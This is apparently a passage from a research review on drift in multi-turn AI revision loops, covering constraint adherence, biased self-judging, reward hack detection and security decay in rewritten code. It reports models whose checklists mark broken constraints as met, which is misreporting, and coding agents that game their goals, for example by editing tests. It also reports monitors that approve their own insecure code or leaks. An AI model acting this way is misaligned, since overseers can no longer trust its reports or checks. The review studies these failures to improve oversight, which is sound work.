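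Adherence and complexity scores need separate thresholds. A monitor that tracks only adherence would show Flash-Lite's plans as stable after turn 2, although they were still growing. Treating complexity as a warning sign could cause a false alarm about GPT-5.4, whose plans kept to their constraints while becoming more complex, though less so than Flash-Lite's.

Sharp breaks also appeared in longer conversations. *From Drift to Snap*, an exploratory study of 26 conversations with Llama 3.1 70B, tracked whether the model kept following instructions such as never using contractions. Of the 21 conversations in which the model eventually broke its instruction, 20 showed a sudden change, most often around turn 10. The sample is tiny, and a rule like this is either kept or broken, which makes a sudden change more likely to appear than it would be for a requirement that a plan can loosen gradually.

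Under pressure, plans in DriftBench stretched or broke limits on resources such as money more often than any other type of constraint. They did so in 25.7% of checks, compared with 3.6% for prohibitions. This roughly fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, which applies to requirements that compete for resources. But only seven of the 234 constraints were resource limits, and Kruthof found no statistically reliable difference in how much pressure worsened adherence to each type.

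Compliance with prohibitions can also decline. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), a Mistral model's compliance with one prohibition fell from 73% at turn 5 to 20% at turn 25, and with another from 100% to 53%. Its compliance with three other prohibitions was 87% or higher at turn 25. A constraint's type therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether a checker can skip it.

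### What reminders and checklists missed

Going back to the brief in the checkpointed runs helped some models and not others, which suggests that losing sight of the constraints doesn't fully explain why models break them. The knows-but-violates rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 76.3% to 72.4% for Flash-Lite and from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama, and it stayed at 25.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 98.7% to 86.8% with GPT-5.4 judging, but its improvement may be larger because a length limit cut off many of its final answers. Among its runs with complete final answers, 11 of the 20 checkpointed runs were non-compliant, compared with all 26 under ordinary pressure.

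Timing may be part of the reason, because the first checkpoint came after turn 2, when Flash-Lite had already lost most of its adherence to the constraints. The model had to repair a plan that was already wrong, which is harder than keeping a good plan intact. A checkpoint before the first request for improvement would be a fairer test of whether reflection prevents drift, but DriftBench does not include one.

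More specific warnings did little better. For the four models with the highest rates, Kruthof had GPT-5.4-mini check every constraint after each of the first five turns and name any that the plan clearly violated. Flash-Lite's rate fell from 76.3% to 50.0%, but the other three showed no detectable change.

The standing instructions required a checklist at the end of every answer, but the models' final checklists never marked a stretched or broken constraint as unmet. In the runs of five commercial models, a judge that examined each constraint separately found 282 cases in which a plan had stretched or broken one. The model's checklist included the constraint in 229 of these cases, marking it as met in 223 and giving no clear verdict in six. The model openly said that it was relaxing the constraint in only 2 of the 282 cases.

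These figures probably overstate how many real violations the checklists missed. When Kruthof had Opus 4.6 review 50 of the 282 cases using only the brief and the final message, it agreed that the plan departed from the constraint in 6, disagreed in 19 and couldn't tell in 25. Many of the unclear cases involved claims that nobody could verify from the text, such as a budget marked as met without a breakdown of costs. But a checklist that never flags clear errors, such as the measles plan's error on the population limit, is no use as a detector. Asking for the actual number next to each constraint would let a reviewer compare the two.

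### Is the model just obeying the latest request?

A simpler explanation is that the model does what the user's last message asks. The user asked for one more component, so at least part of the added complexity comes from following instructions. In that case, the larger plan isn't drift, because the user has changed the request.

Kruthof accepts that adapting to the latest turn may explain part of the effect. Kruthof's main argument against this explanation is that failure rates range from 7.9% to 93.4% even though every model received the same messages. The argument is weak because some models may favor the latest message more than others.

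GPT-5.4's results are better evidence. Its plans became more complex in response to the requests while their adherence to the constraints held steady, so the requests did not force a model to give up the constraints. The standing instructions also told the model to refuse any refinement that would break a hard constraint.

Published rules for resolving conflicts between instructions also support keeping the original constraints. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules for its models, a developer's instructions outrank a user's. Between instructions of equal rank, explicit ones override implicit ones, and later ones override earlier ones only if the conflict remains. "Make it more novel" doesn't explicitly cancel a minimum sample size, so under these rules the model should still keep to the minimum. The rules are not evidence that models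 do this in practice.

Some models favor the latest message. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a user who mentions having high blood pressure and wanting to lose weight, then later asks for a weekly exercise plan to share with a partner who has asthma and wants to build muscle. In all eight attempts, the original model planned for the partner's muscle gain and ignored the user's goal of losing weight. After reinforcement learning on single requests, with a bonus only for answers that met every criterion, five of eight attempts passed, so training can reduce this tendency even without long conversations.

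Models often keep following a constraint after the user withdraws it, so they don't always obey the latest message. *StateWise* (2026) cites earlier work in which a small model followed withdrawn constraints at a rate that rose from 1% to 40% as the number of constraints grew. In its own experiments, training a Llama model to obey constraints made it more likely to return to withdrawn ones. Poor tracking of which requirements are in force could explain both this failure and the dropping of constraints that still apply. These failures also suggest that a test of constraint following should include some withdrawn constraints, because otherwise it will reward models that keep following constraints regardless of whether they still apply.

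DriftBench can't fully separate obedience from drift, because its requests never specify whether the old constraints still apply. In *SEQUOR* (2026), another multi-turn benchmark, the user explicitly tells the model either to keep the earlier constraints or to forget them. Adding "all the original constraints still apply" to each of Kruthof's requests would be an easy way to find out how much of the fall is due to misunderstanding.

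### A stable level can still be a bad one

*Drift No More?* is more optimistic, arguing that drift settles at a stable level, or equilibrium, instead of growing without limit. Its main measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. At each turn, the researchers compare the test model's next-word probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, the reference model, which is given the original goal and the same conversation.

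One of their two experiments resembles a revision loop. A model rewrites a passage over eight turns and is supposed to keep to three bullet points, an academic tone and a word limit, while the user asks for a more conversational style and a personal anecdote. These requests conflict with the constraints, unlike most requests in DriftBench. In the other experiment, models play customers of shops and airlines, so it tests staying in a role rather than revising a document.

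To estimate the equilibrium, the researchers fit a straight line to the change in divergence D from one turn to the next:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ

The estimated equilibrium is D = −a/b, where the predicted change is zero. The paper interprets a negative b as a restoring force that pulls the model back when it strays. For Llama 3.1 70B on the rewriting task, a is 15.507 and b is −1.049, so the equilibrium is about 14.8.

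The fit doesn't show much of a restoring force, however. Moving Dₜ to the other side gives Dₜ₊₁ = 15.507 − 0.049Dₜ. A divergence of 10 now predicts about 15.0 next, and a divergence of 20 predicts about 14.5, so the current value has almost no influence on the next one. Independent random numbers scattered around 15 would also give a slope near −1 in the original fit, even though nothing pulls them back. The result is evidence that the divergence did not build up over eight turns, but it is weak evidence about whether a conversation that has gone wrong would recover.

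The evidence for reminders is also mixed. In the customer experiment, reminders reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a model judge's ratings for all three models. On the rewriting task, they lowered the estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it for the 70B model from 14.8 to 15.7. The 8B model's slope with reminders was −2.444, which would multiply any distance from the equilibrium by −1.444 at each turn. A value 1 point above the equilibrium would be followed by one 1.4 points below it and then one 2.1 points above it, so the fitted line does not describe a stable equilibrium. Estimates based on only seven changes between eight turns are bound to be unreliable.

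Although GPT-4.1 receives the original goal, this measure also doesn't check the plan against its original constraints. Both models continue from the same conversation, including any errors already in it. If the last version dropped a budget ceiling and GPT-4.1 would continue from that version in the same way as the other model, the divergence is low even though the ceiling is still missing.

Flash-Lite's results in DriftBench fit the idea of an equilibrium reasonably well, since its adherence leveled off after turn 2, with about four in five plans failing. Knowing that drift has stopped growing helps predict the results of a long chain, but a user also needs to know whether the failure rate is acceptable.

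### Twelve turns without the original request

Models in DriftBench can always look back at the brief, but the four models in *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) could not. From the second of 12 turns onward, they saw only their own last answer and an instruction such as "improve it" or "make this idea more novel and surprising". The tasks were 50 scientific ideas, 50 coding problems and 50 difficult mathematics problems.

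They measured movement with embeddings, where Vₜ is the list of numbers representing the answer at turn t and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction:

drift from origin = 1 − cos(V₁, Vₜ)

turn-to-turn volatility = 1 − cos(Vₜ₋₁, Vₜ)

Two further measures are the share of two- and three-word phrases that are new to the conversation and the length of each answer relative to the first answer. Unit tests scored the code, and a Gemini model compared the mathematics answers with known solutions and rated the ideas.

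Drift from origin is what this report calls an origin check, and volatility is what it calls a step check. The two can differ widely, as the results for ideas show. When Claude Sonnet 4 had to make its ideas more novel, the average change in a single turn never exceeded 0.242, but by turn 12 the average distance from the first idea was 0.734. A gate that accepted any change below 0.25 would have passed the average revision at every turn.

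One of these chains began by proposing swarms of small sensors that follow ocean currents, an idea the Gemini judge rated 5 out of 10 for feasibility. The second version proposed engineered "cyborg plankton" and scored 2. The third proposed quantum-entangled organisms forming an ocean-sized mind and scored 1. The version at turn 12 described the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography.

The model had followed the latest instruction, and its originality score rose from 6 to 9. But the original request also called for a feasible idea of 100 to 200 words, and that requirement still applied. Claude's answers under this instruction grew to about 4.2 times their initial length on average. At that rate, an answer that started at the 100-word minimum would have ended at about 420 words, more than twice the maximum. When the same model was told to make ideas more practical, its ideas reached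 nearly perfect feasibility scores by turn 8, so repeated revision did not inevitably make ideas absurd.

Extra turns helped most in mathematics. Over the 12 turns, Claude's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 6.9% to 40.5%. The instruction to elaborate on each step worked best, raising the Llama model's accuracy to 82%. That is surprisingly high for such a small model on olympiad-level problems and worth confirming with a different grader. But in code, high initial pass rates often fell to near zero by turn 4.

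Embedding distance would have been a poor guide to either result, because by that measure the code and mathematics answers changed little in meaning. In one problem, Javaji and colleagues asked Claude only to improve its solution. Claude reached the correct answer, n ≥ 14, at turn 3 and kept it through turn 6, but switched to n ≥ 15 at turn 7 and defended that answer until the end.

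## Can a judge who follows the revisions still see the drift?

Embedding distance can show that an answer has changed, but not whether it has become worse. That requires a judge, and in many revision loops the judge is the same model that writes the revisions and can still see the earlier rounds. In an experiment with college application essays, the judge inside the loop rated the rewritten essays much higher than human readers did, while a fresh copy of the same model, reading one essay at a time, roughly agreed with the humans.

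### One essay, three kinds of judge

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a model acted as judge. It scored the essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, gave it an overall score, and suggested improvements. A second copy acted as author and rewrote the essay using the scores and suggestions. Five rounds produced six versions of each essay, counting the original. They ran the experiment once with GPT-3.5 in both roles and once with GPT-4 in both.

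Three kinds of judge then rated the versions, all with the same scoring guide:

| Judge | What the judge saw | Effect on the next version |
|---|---|---|
| Judge inside the loop | The current essay and earlier rounds | Its scores and advice guided the rewrite |
| Fresh judge (same model) | One essay | None |
| Human readers | One essay | None |

The human readers were 23 native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject. Three of them rated each essay, and none saw two versions from the same chain, so they could not rate an essay higher for having improved.

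With GPT-3.5, the judge inside the loop and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. Once the rewriting began, the inside judge's scores rose well above the humans' and stayed high, even though the human scores fell in the last round. The fresh judge's scores stayed close to the human scores.

The fresh judge was also GPT-3.5, but it didn't overrate the rewrites as much as the inside judge did. GPT-3.5 being a poor judge of essays therefore can't fully explain the inflated scores. The result also makes one of Pan and colleagues' own explanations less convincing. They suggest that the author and judge, being the same model, share the same weaknesses, so the essay drifts toward text that both misjudge. The inflation seems to depend on the conversation as well as the model. For example, the inside judge might recommend more vivid details, then score the next version higher for including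 them. That would fit the scores, but the experiment doesn't test it.

The agreement between GPT-3.5 and the humans also depended on which quality they were judging. Both rated grammar and punctuation as improving throughout the chain. For depth, detail and style, the humans saw no further improvement after the first rewrite, or saw a decline in the last few rounds. This pattern, which a single overall score would hide, suggests that most of the improvement came from the first rewrite.

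GPT-4 did better. It still scored the middle versions higher than humans did, but the human scores rose toward the end instead of falling. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and both are several generations old, so the experiment is better evidence that this failure can happen than of how often it happens now.

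Even the human scores don't reflect whether the essay is still true, because the scoring guide covers grammar, depth, detail and style but not accuracy. If the author invented a touching childhood memory, the essay could score higher with all three judges even though it no longer described the applicant. A fresh judge who sees only the latest version can assess its quality, but needs the original to check that it is still the same person's story.

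### Equal histories mattered more than long ones

Pan and colleagues also varied how much of the past each copy of the model could see. Author and judge each saw either one or three earlier rounds, which gives four combinations and 92 chains per model. The results for GPT-3.5 were:

| | Judge sees 1 round | Judge sees 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Author sees 1 round** | Clear gap between judge and humans | No significant gap |
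| **Author sees 3 rounds** | No significant gap | Largest gap |

A gap between the judge's scores and the humans' appeared when the author and judge had the same view of the past. If a long memory were what corrupts the judge, both combinations in the right-hand column should show a gap, and neither on the left should. The judge sees the same amount of history in both left-hand cells, yet its scores departed clearly from the humans' only when the author's view matched its own.

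In Pan and colleagues' explanation, the two copies start with different instructions, one to write and one to judge, but those instructions become a smaller part of what each copy reads as the conversation grows. Because both copies read the same conversation, they come to misread the scoring guide in the same way.

This is plausible, but each cell of the table is based on only 23 essays, so there may be a real gap even where the difference is not statistically significant. It would be risky to conclude that a designer can fix a loop by giving the judge three rounds of history and the author one. Giving the judge no history is simpler, and the fresh judge's scores directly support doing so.

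### Do newer models improve their own work at all?

An overgenerous judge would matter less if the revision loop reliably improved its output. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law exam questions, mathematics and humanities essays. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response correctly identifies the main phenomenon in a passage. The model answers and can then revise up to four times. GPT-4.1 checks each version, and an answer passes only if it meets every item.

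A model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of ten items would meet all ten, and so pass, only 35% of the time. Even so, the models had plenty of room to improve, and their pass rates changed little between the first and fifth answers. The changes ranged from a loss of 2.5 percentage points to a gain of 2.6. GPT-5 rose from 27.5% to 29.1%, and GPT-4.1 fell from 23.4% to 21.8%.

Lee and colleagues then gave the models more help, which shows where the difficulty lies:

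| Model | First answer | Fifth answer, no help | Fifth answer, checklist shown | Fifth answer, failed items named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |

Both models could fix far more faults than they could find. When the researchers named only half of the checklist items, the models fixed those but still struggled with the rest.

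The last two columns overstate how good the answers became, because GPT-4.1 grades each answer on the same checklist that the model has just read. The half-checklist result shows that a model can satisfy every criterion it has been shown and still leave the other faults in place.

A flat pass rate is also weak evidence that nothing drifted. If a round of revision fixes 5% of the answers and spoils another 5%, the average doesn't change. The benchmark also doesn't repeat the essay experiment, because the models in the version without help weren't given a score to raise. But it does show that recent models can go through five rounds of revision with almost no improvement, which makes any rise in the loop's own ratings suspicious.

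These results seem to conflict with the gains in *Self-Refine*, but that paper's prompts asked for specific criticism before each rewrite, while Lee and colleagues left the model to identify any faults itself. Most models stopped revising around the third or fourth turn, when most of their answers still failed. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became 69.7% shorter after the first turn, and in one example it concluded by the third turn that the answer needed no substantive changes. The fact that a model has stopped revising is therefore poor evidence that the work is finished.

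### Models go easier on work in their own turn

A common way to add a check to a loop is to ask a follow-up question in the same conversation, such as "Is this patch correct?" This is simple and takes less compute than starting again, because the model has already processed the conversation. But Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that asking in the same conversation makes the check less reliable.

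They kept the work the same and changed only where it appeared. In the baseline, a model rated a piece of code or an action that a user had pasted into a new conversation. In the second format, the model rated its work in the same response that produced it, and in the third, it did so in answer to a follow-up question. They tested 10 models on tasks that included repairing software and handling confidential email.

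For the software repairs, real tests showed which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Where the model rated its own patch | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
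|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| Follow-up question | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |
| Same response | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |

At an AUROC of 0.89, the judge makes about 11 times as many ordering mistakes as it would in a new conversation. Ratings also rose more for broken patches than for working ones. In one test, a monitor was five times as likely to approve insecure code that the model had written after following malicious instructions hidden in a file. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak was its own previous action. Reversals in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times rarer.

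Telling the model who wrote the work made little difference. In a new conversation, average ratings for "you wrote this" and "another model wrote this" were typically within half a point of each other on the 10-point scale. More reasoning didn't reliably help either. The ratings depended instead on whether the work appeared in the model's own part of the conversation, and in the coding tests this effect was strongest when that model had actually produced the work.

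A test of a revision loop has to use the loop's own revisions. The usual test of a monitor instead uses saved examples, often from other models or people. On another model's patches, the follow-up and same-response formats both scored 0.99, so a developer would see no problem until the monitor began to check its own work.

This finding doesn't fit the essay experiment exactly. The judge in that experiment had written criticism rather than essays, so it may have been committed to its own advice. Khullar and colleagues also didn't test long conversations, in which a model might see ten of its own revisions and ten of its own approvals, so we can't tell from their results whether the bias would grow with each round or level off.

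A model judging in a new conversation may still show self-preference, the tendency to favor its own text over the alternatives. Khullar and colleagues distinguish this from the effect they report, and earlier researchers have traced it partly to the familiarity of the model's own style. Using a different model as judge should help, although models from the same family also tend to favor each other's text.

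### Accepting a correction is easier than finding a fault

If models are lenient toward their own work, they might also resist corrections to it. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with instructions that a program can check, such as writing everything in capital letters or including a certain word. They collected drafts that broke an instruction and, for each draft, found one small edit that the program confirmed would fix it without breaking another instruction. The model that had written the draft then decided, in the same conversation, whether to accept the edit. A different model, seeing the draft for the first time, also decided whether to accept it.

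Models showed no sign of defending their own drafts against good edits. Across 85 drafts from four models, the models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and fresh models rejected 20.4%. The 5.1-point difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 12.9 points fewer rejections by the models that wrote the drafts to 2.7 points more.

Guey and Bougault acknowledge a flaw in their comparison. The fresh judge was always a different kind of model from the one that wrote the draft, and some kinds are stricter than others. Each model that had written the drafts rejected between 14% and 18% of the edits, while fresh judges rejected between 9% and 44%, so the pooled difference depends heavily on which model judged which model's draft. The study also used mid-range models, because the strongest ones made too few mistakes on such simple instructions.

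This result still fits with the others better than it first appears to. Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate their own work as a whole, without pointing out any faults. Guey and Bougault showed the model one specific repair and asked for a yes or no. Lee and colleagues found the same contrast within a single benchmark, where models that had barely improved their answers on their own fixed most of the faults that someone named. A reviewer of a revision chain will probably learn more by asking a model "Does the plan still exclude counties with fewer than 10,000 residents?" than by asking "Is the plan still good?"

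In 38 of 39 rejections, the author objected that the edit was inadequate or broke something else. One edit added a required name to a limerick but spoiled the rhyme scheme. The program approved it because rhyme was not among the instructions it could check. Some of these objections may have been mistaken, and a model's stated reason isn't always its real one. But the limerick shows how a check on a single edit can confirm an improvement and miss the damage. A series of such edits could satisfy every checkable instruction and still produce a very bad poem.

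### Judging one run alone or next to others

A judge who starts fresh may still have nothing to compare against. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested whether models recognize reward hacking more easily when they can compare several runs. Its benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 conversations between a user and a coding assistant, averaging about 26 messages. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the conversations, and three software engineers reviewed them. In 268 the assistant games its goal, for instance by extending a time limit instead of making slow code faster, and the other 249 are honest.

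The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it saw one conversation at a time and 63% when it saw them in groups. These figures are easy to misread as the share of hacks that it caught. They are macro F1 scores, which average a score for recognizing hacked runs with a score for recognizing honest ones. Each of the two scores combines precision P, the share of the detector's labels that are right, with recall R, the share of the relevant runs that it finds:

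F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A detector that called every run in TRACE honest would have an F1 of 0% on the hacked runs. On the honest runs, its recall would be 100% and its precision 48% (249/517), for an F1 of 65%. The average of the two F1 scores is about 33%. Against that baseline, 45% is poor and 63% is a modest improvement.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored low when it judged runs one at a time because it missed a great many hacks, though every run it flagged was a hack. It gained the most from comparison, improving by 34 points when it saw runs in groups of ten. Deshpande and colleagues read a sample of the detectors' explanations and found that correct ones often contrasted what the assistant did with what a legitimate solution would look like. Honest runs in the group provide examples of legitimate solutions.

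In TRACE, showing models five runs instead of one gave most of the improvement in naming the type of hack, and going to ten added less. Models also identified hacks better when 90% of the group was honest than when only 25% was. This is a problem for a revision chain, because neighboring versions probably share any earlier fault. The origin is the only version that can't have drifted. TRACE compares separate runs rather than versions of one document, so it supports giving the judge something to compare with but doesn't measure how well an origin check would work.

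*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. It gave coding agents easy opportunities to cheat, such as writing the expected test answers into a program or editing the test files, and a model judge was highly effective at catching unambiguous cases. This is compatible with the result from Deshpande and colleagues, who deliberately asked for subtle hacks that a detector would need careful thought to spot. Their detectors also did much better on mechanical tricks with tests than on hacks that depended on intent and context. Slow drift in a plan or an essay is more like the hacks that depend on intent and context.

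### Approval in the record misleads the judge

When detectors in TRACE missed a hack, it was often because the user had accepted the solution without noticing the trick. The detector would then call the run honest because "the user explicitly accepted this". Detectors made a similar mistake when the assistant openly admitted a weakness, as if admitting it made it harmless.

In a revision chain, this kind of evidence accumulates. By the tenth version, the record may contain nine approvals of small changes but no approval of the total change. A judge who reads the whole record could easily take these approvals as consent to the final result. The closing claims of compliance in DriftBench may have misled its model judges in the same way.

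Deleting the whole history would go too far, because the judge would also lose any changes that the user asked for, such as a higher budget. A reasonable compromise is to start a new conversation and give the judge the original request and version, the current version, and a list of changes that the user explicitly asked for. The list leaves out changes that the user merely didn't object to. The approvals, the model's explanations and its earlier scores can stay in a separate log for finding out when something went wrong.

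None of these experiments tested that exact combination, and the evidence for its parts is uneven. The evidence for using a new conversation is strong for short coding tasks, but the evidence for essays is older. The case for leaving out approvals rests on a reading of 34 conversations per detector.

### Do people miss gradual change too?

Many reviewers are people, and a widely repeated finding is that people accept wrongdoing more readily when it grows slowly. The best-known source is *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009). In its first study, participants approved or rejected estimates of the money in a jar of pennies, and earned more by approving high ones. The paper reported that they accepted inflated estimates more often when the inflation grew by 40 cents a round than when it appeared all at once.

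This finding can't support a claim about human reviewers today. A direct replication of one of the paper's studies did not confirm the original results, Max Bazerman reported in February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a website about the data behind papers that Francesca Gino co-wrote. Bazerman took part in the replication but never had the raw data from the original studies. He no longer stands by the paper's claims.

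A failed replication doesn't show that people are good at noticing slow change. Gino and Bazerman also drew on separate vision research, in which people often missed gradual changes. But someone watching a picture change slowly can compare it only with what they remember, whereas someone reviewing a document can put the first and latest versions side by side.

The essay experiment also leaves the question open, because Pan and colleagues made sure that no human reader followed a chain of revisions. Their results show how people judge a single version, not how they judge one after approving all the earlier drafts. A fairly simple experiment could test this by having one group of readers approve or reject each revision in order, while another sees only the original request and the final version. If the first group missed more broken requirements in the same final version, following the revisions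 would be the likely cause.

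## Does code lose its safeguards over repeated rewrites?

Safeguards are easy to lose because a program usually runs well without them. A safeguard, such as a limit on input size or a check that a user has permission to open a file, matters only when something goes wrong, so someone who tries the program with normal input won't notice that one is missing. When models rewrote secure programs ten times in response to general requests, many of the programs became less secure. But when researchers told models about specific flaws and stopped after a few rounds, security mostly improved.

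### Ten secure programs, rewritten ten times

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten pieces of C and Java code in which neither automatic tools nor experts had found any vulnerabilities. GPT-4o rewrote each piece ten times under each of four kinds of prompt, producing 400 samples. After every round, they looked for flaws with automatic tools and by hand. They report that critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds.

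One chain began with a function that safely allocated memory, and the prompts asked for more efficiency. In round 1, GPT-4o removed the bounds check, which stops a program from writing outside the memory set aside for it. By round 3 the code was reusing memory unsafely, and by round 5 it had buffers that could fail when several tasks ran at once. In round 7 the model wrote its own memory pool, which could keep using memory it had already released. In round 10 it added complicated pointer arithmetic that could overflow a buffer.

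An origin check, which compares each version with the original, would have stopped this chain after one round even if it looked only for the bounds check. A step check, which compares each version with the one before it, would have compared the memory pool in round 7 with code that had already lost the bounds check.

| Kind of prompt | Flaws found | Critical flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Add a feature | 158 | 29 |
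| Make it more efficient | 124 | 37 |
| "Make this code better" and similar | 67 | 14 |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 |

Not all of these flaws are lost safeguards. A request for a new login method requires new code, which can have its own flaws even if every old check remains. The efficiency prompts are better evidence of lost safeguards because the requested functionality stayed the same, and 42.7% of the resulting flaws involved memory safety.

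The 37.6% figure appears only in the abstract, and it can't be an increase over the original programs, because they had no known flaws. The paper reports 387 distinct flaws, but its averages per sample (2.1 in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10) imply about 1,850 across all 400 samples. These numbers can both be right if the total counts each flaw once, while the averages count it in every version that contains it. In that case, flaws lasted for nearly five versions on average.

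The experiment is also small, with ten programs and one model that is now old. People reviewed the code as part of the measurement, but nobody reviewed it between rounds. The programs started with no known flaws, so their flaw counts could only stay at zero or rise.

Every frontier agent tested in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) still copied vulnerabilities from existing code into new code. In 69.9% of later reviews of their own work, the agents identified the vulnerabilities they had introduced. As with the research plans in DriftBench, the models did not always follow rules they knew.

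### Two ways to score a chain

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, ran a larger version of this experiment with 24 Python and Java programs of 25 to 392 lines. They used similar kinds of prompt and again ran ten rounds. Their main tool was Semgrep, a scanner that reads code without running it and looks for known insecure patterns. If V(P) is the number of vulnerabilities in program P, their two main measures are:

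degradation rate = share of chains in which V(Pₙ) > V(P₀)

monotonicity rate = share of steps in which V(Pᵢ₊₁) ≤ V(Pᵢ)

The degradation rate checks code against the original version, while the monotonicity rate checks each step against the one before it. Suppose every chain has ten steps, and one step in each adds a flaw that no later step removes. The monotonicity rate is then 90%, which looks good, but the degradation rate is 100%.

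With GPT-4o, 43.7% of 96 chains had more vulnerabilities after ten rounds than at the start. The rate was 52.8% for requests to add features and 28.6% for requests to improve security. (The rates for the four kinds of prompt average 41.0%, which doesn't match the overall figure if each kind had 24 chains, so the breakdown is only approximate.)

The 43.7% includes flaws of every severity. In a later experiment that counted only critical and high-severity flaws, the degradation rate was 10.5% for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. These are different models, so the lower rates don't show how many of GPT-4o's flaws were minor.

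### Why a scanner at every step missed the damage

An obvious defense is to scan each new version and reject any that adds a vulnerability, so the scanner's count can't rise. Chen and colleagues tested this on GPT-5-Nano, and no chain of rewrites ended with a higher count of serious flaws detected by the scanner.

They also measured hidden degradation, a loss of security that the scanner doesn't report. Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the first and last versions of each program and counted problems such as missing defenses. Its reviews didn't affect which revisions the gate accepted.

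| Check at each step | Chains with more serious flaws visible to the scanner | Chains with hidden degradation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Scanner | 0% | 20.8% |
| Program's own tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Tests and scanner | 0% | 12.5% |
| Full SCAFFOLD-CEGIS system | 0% | 2.1% |

The scanner missed this damage because it looks for bad code, and a deleted safeguard leaves nothing to match. In one chain, the model deleted a function called `validate_user_input` when asked to simplify the code. The program still built its database queries safely, so two scanners reported nothing new, although user input now reached the database without a separate check. In another chain, the model replaced specific error handling with an empty block that discarded every error when asked to improve performance.

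This blind spot explains why the gate didn't help, but not why hidden degradation rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treats a passed scan as proof of safety and attempts larger changes. Their figures don't support this, because the chains with a scanner gate changed about 71,300 lines in total and the chains without one changed about 72,000. The percentages are consistent with 96 chains per setting, so the rise would be from 12 chains to 20, which could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that the scanner gate gave a perfect score but provided no visible protection against hidden damage.

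### What anchors protect

SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, the system that Chen and colleagues built, adds a list of things that must survive each rewrite. They call these anchors, and there are three main kinds:

- Required functions, such as those whose names begin with "validate" or "sanitize". The system also works backward from dangerous operations, such as running a database command, to find the functions that guard them.
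- Required patterns, such as a line that raises an error when a user lacks permission.
- Invariants, which are rules that must hold throughout the program. For example, every file path must go through a step that puts it into a standard form.

Each new version must pass the program's tests, add no flaws that the scanner detects, stay within a limit on the number of changed lines, and keep its anchors. If a version fails, the system sends the model a description of the problem and lets it try again. After too many failures, the system keeps the previous version.

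Hidden degradation fell to 2.1% under the full system, or about 2 chains in 96. Unlike the rise under the scanner gate, this drop is too large to dismiss as chance. The anchors probably account for much of the improvement, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. The closest comparison is the gate with tests and a scanner, at 12.5%, and the full system differs from it in three ways: the anchors, the limit on changed lines, and the feedback after failures. Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, but they did not report hidden degradation rates for those tests.

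With the protection in place, the system completed only 77.1% of the requested changes, so some programs may have stayed safe because they weren't changed.

Anchors can't protect a safeguard that the system fails to recognize or one that the original program never had. Some anchors check only a function's name, inputs and type of output. A validation function could keep all three but start accepting everything, or it could remain in the file after the rest of the program has stopped calling it.

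The anchors can drift too. In every round, the system looks for anchors again in the current version, lets less important ones expire, and may downgrade a strict anchor to a warning if accepted changes keep breaking it. This lets the program evolve, but the loop can also gradually change the baseline its revisions are checked against. A fixed list from the first version would be safer for safeguards that must never be removed.

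### When rewriting improves security

Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025), in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, got much better results with a method in which a model reviews its failed attempts before trying again. Five open-weight coding models wrote programs for 1,404 tasks in eight languages. A scanner checked each program, and the model then received the original task, all its earlier attempts and the scanner's findings, with instructions to fix the problems through small, targeted changes.

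The average share of programs that the scanner classed as secure rose from 70.7% to 79.4% over three rounds. The first round contributed 6.0 points, the second 1.7 and the third 1.0. In the third round, only about 1 to 2% of programs went from secure to insecure, but that was roughly one for every two that the loop fixed. Datta and colleagues recommend one round by default, with more only for programs that are still insecure.

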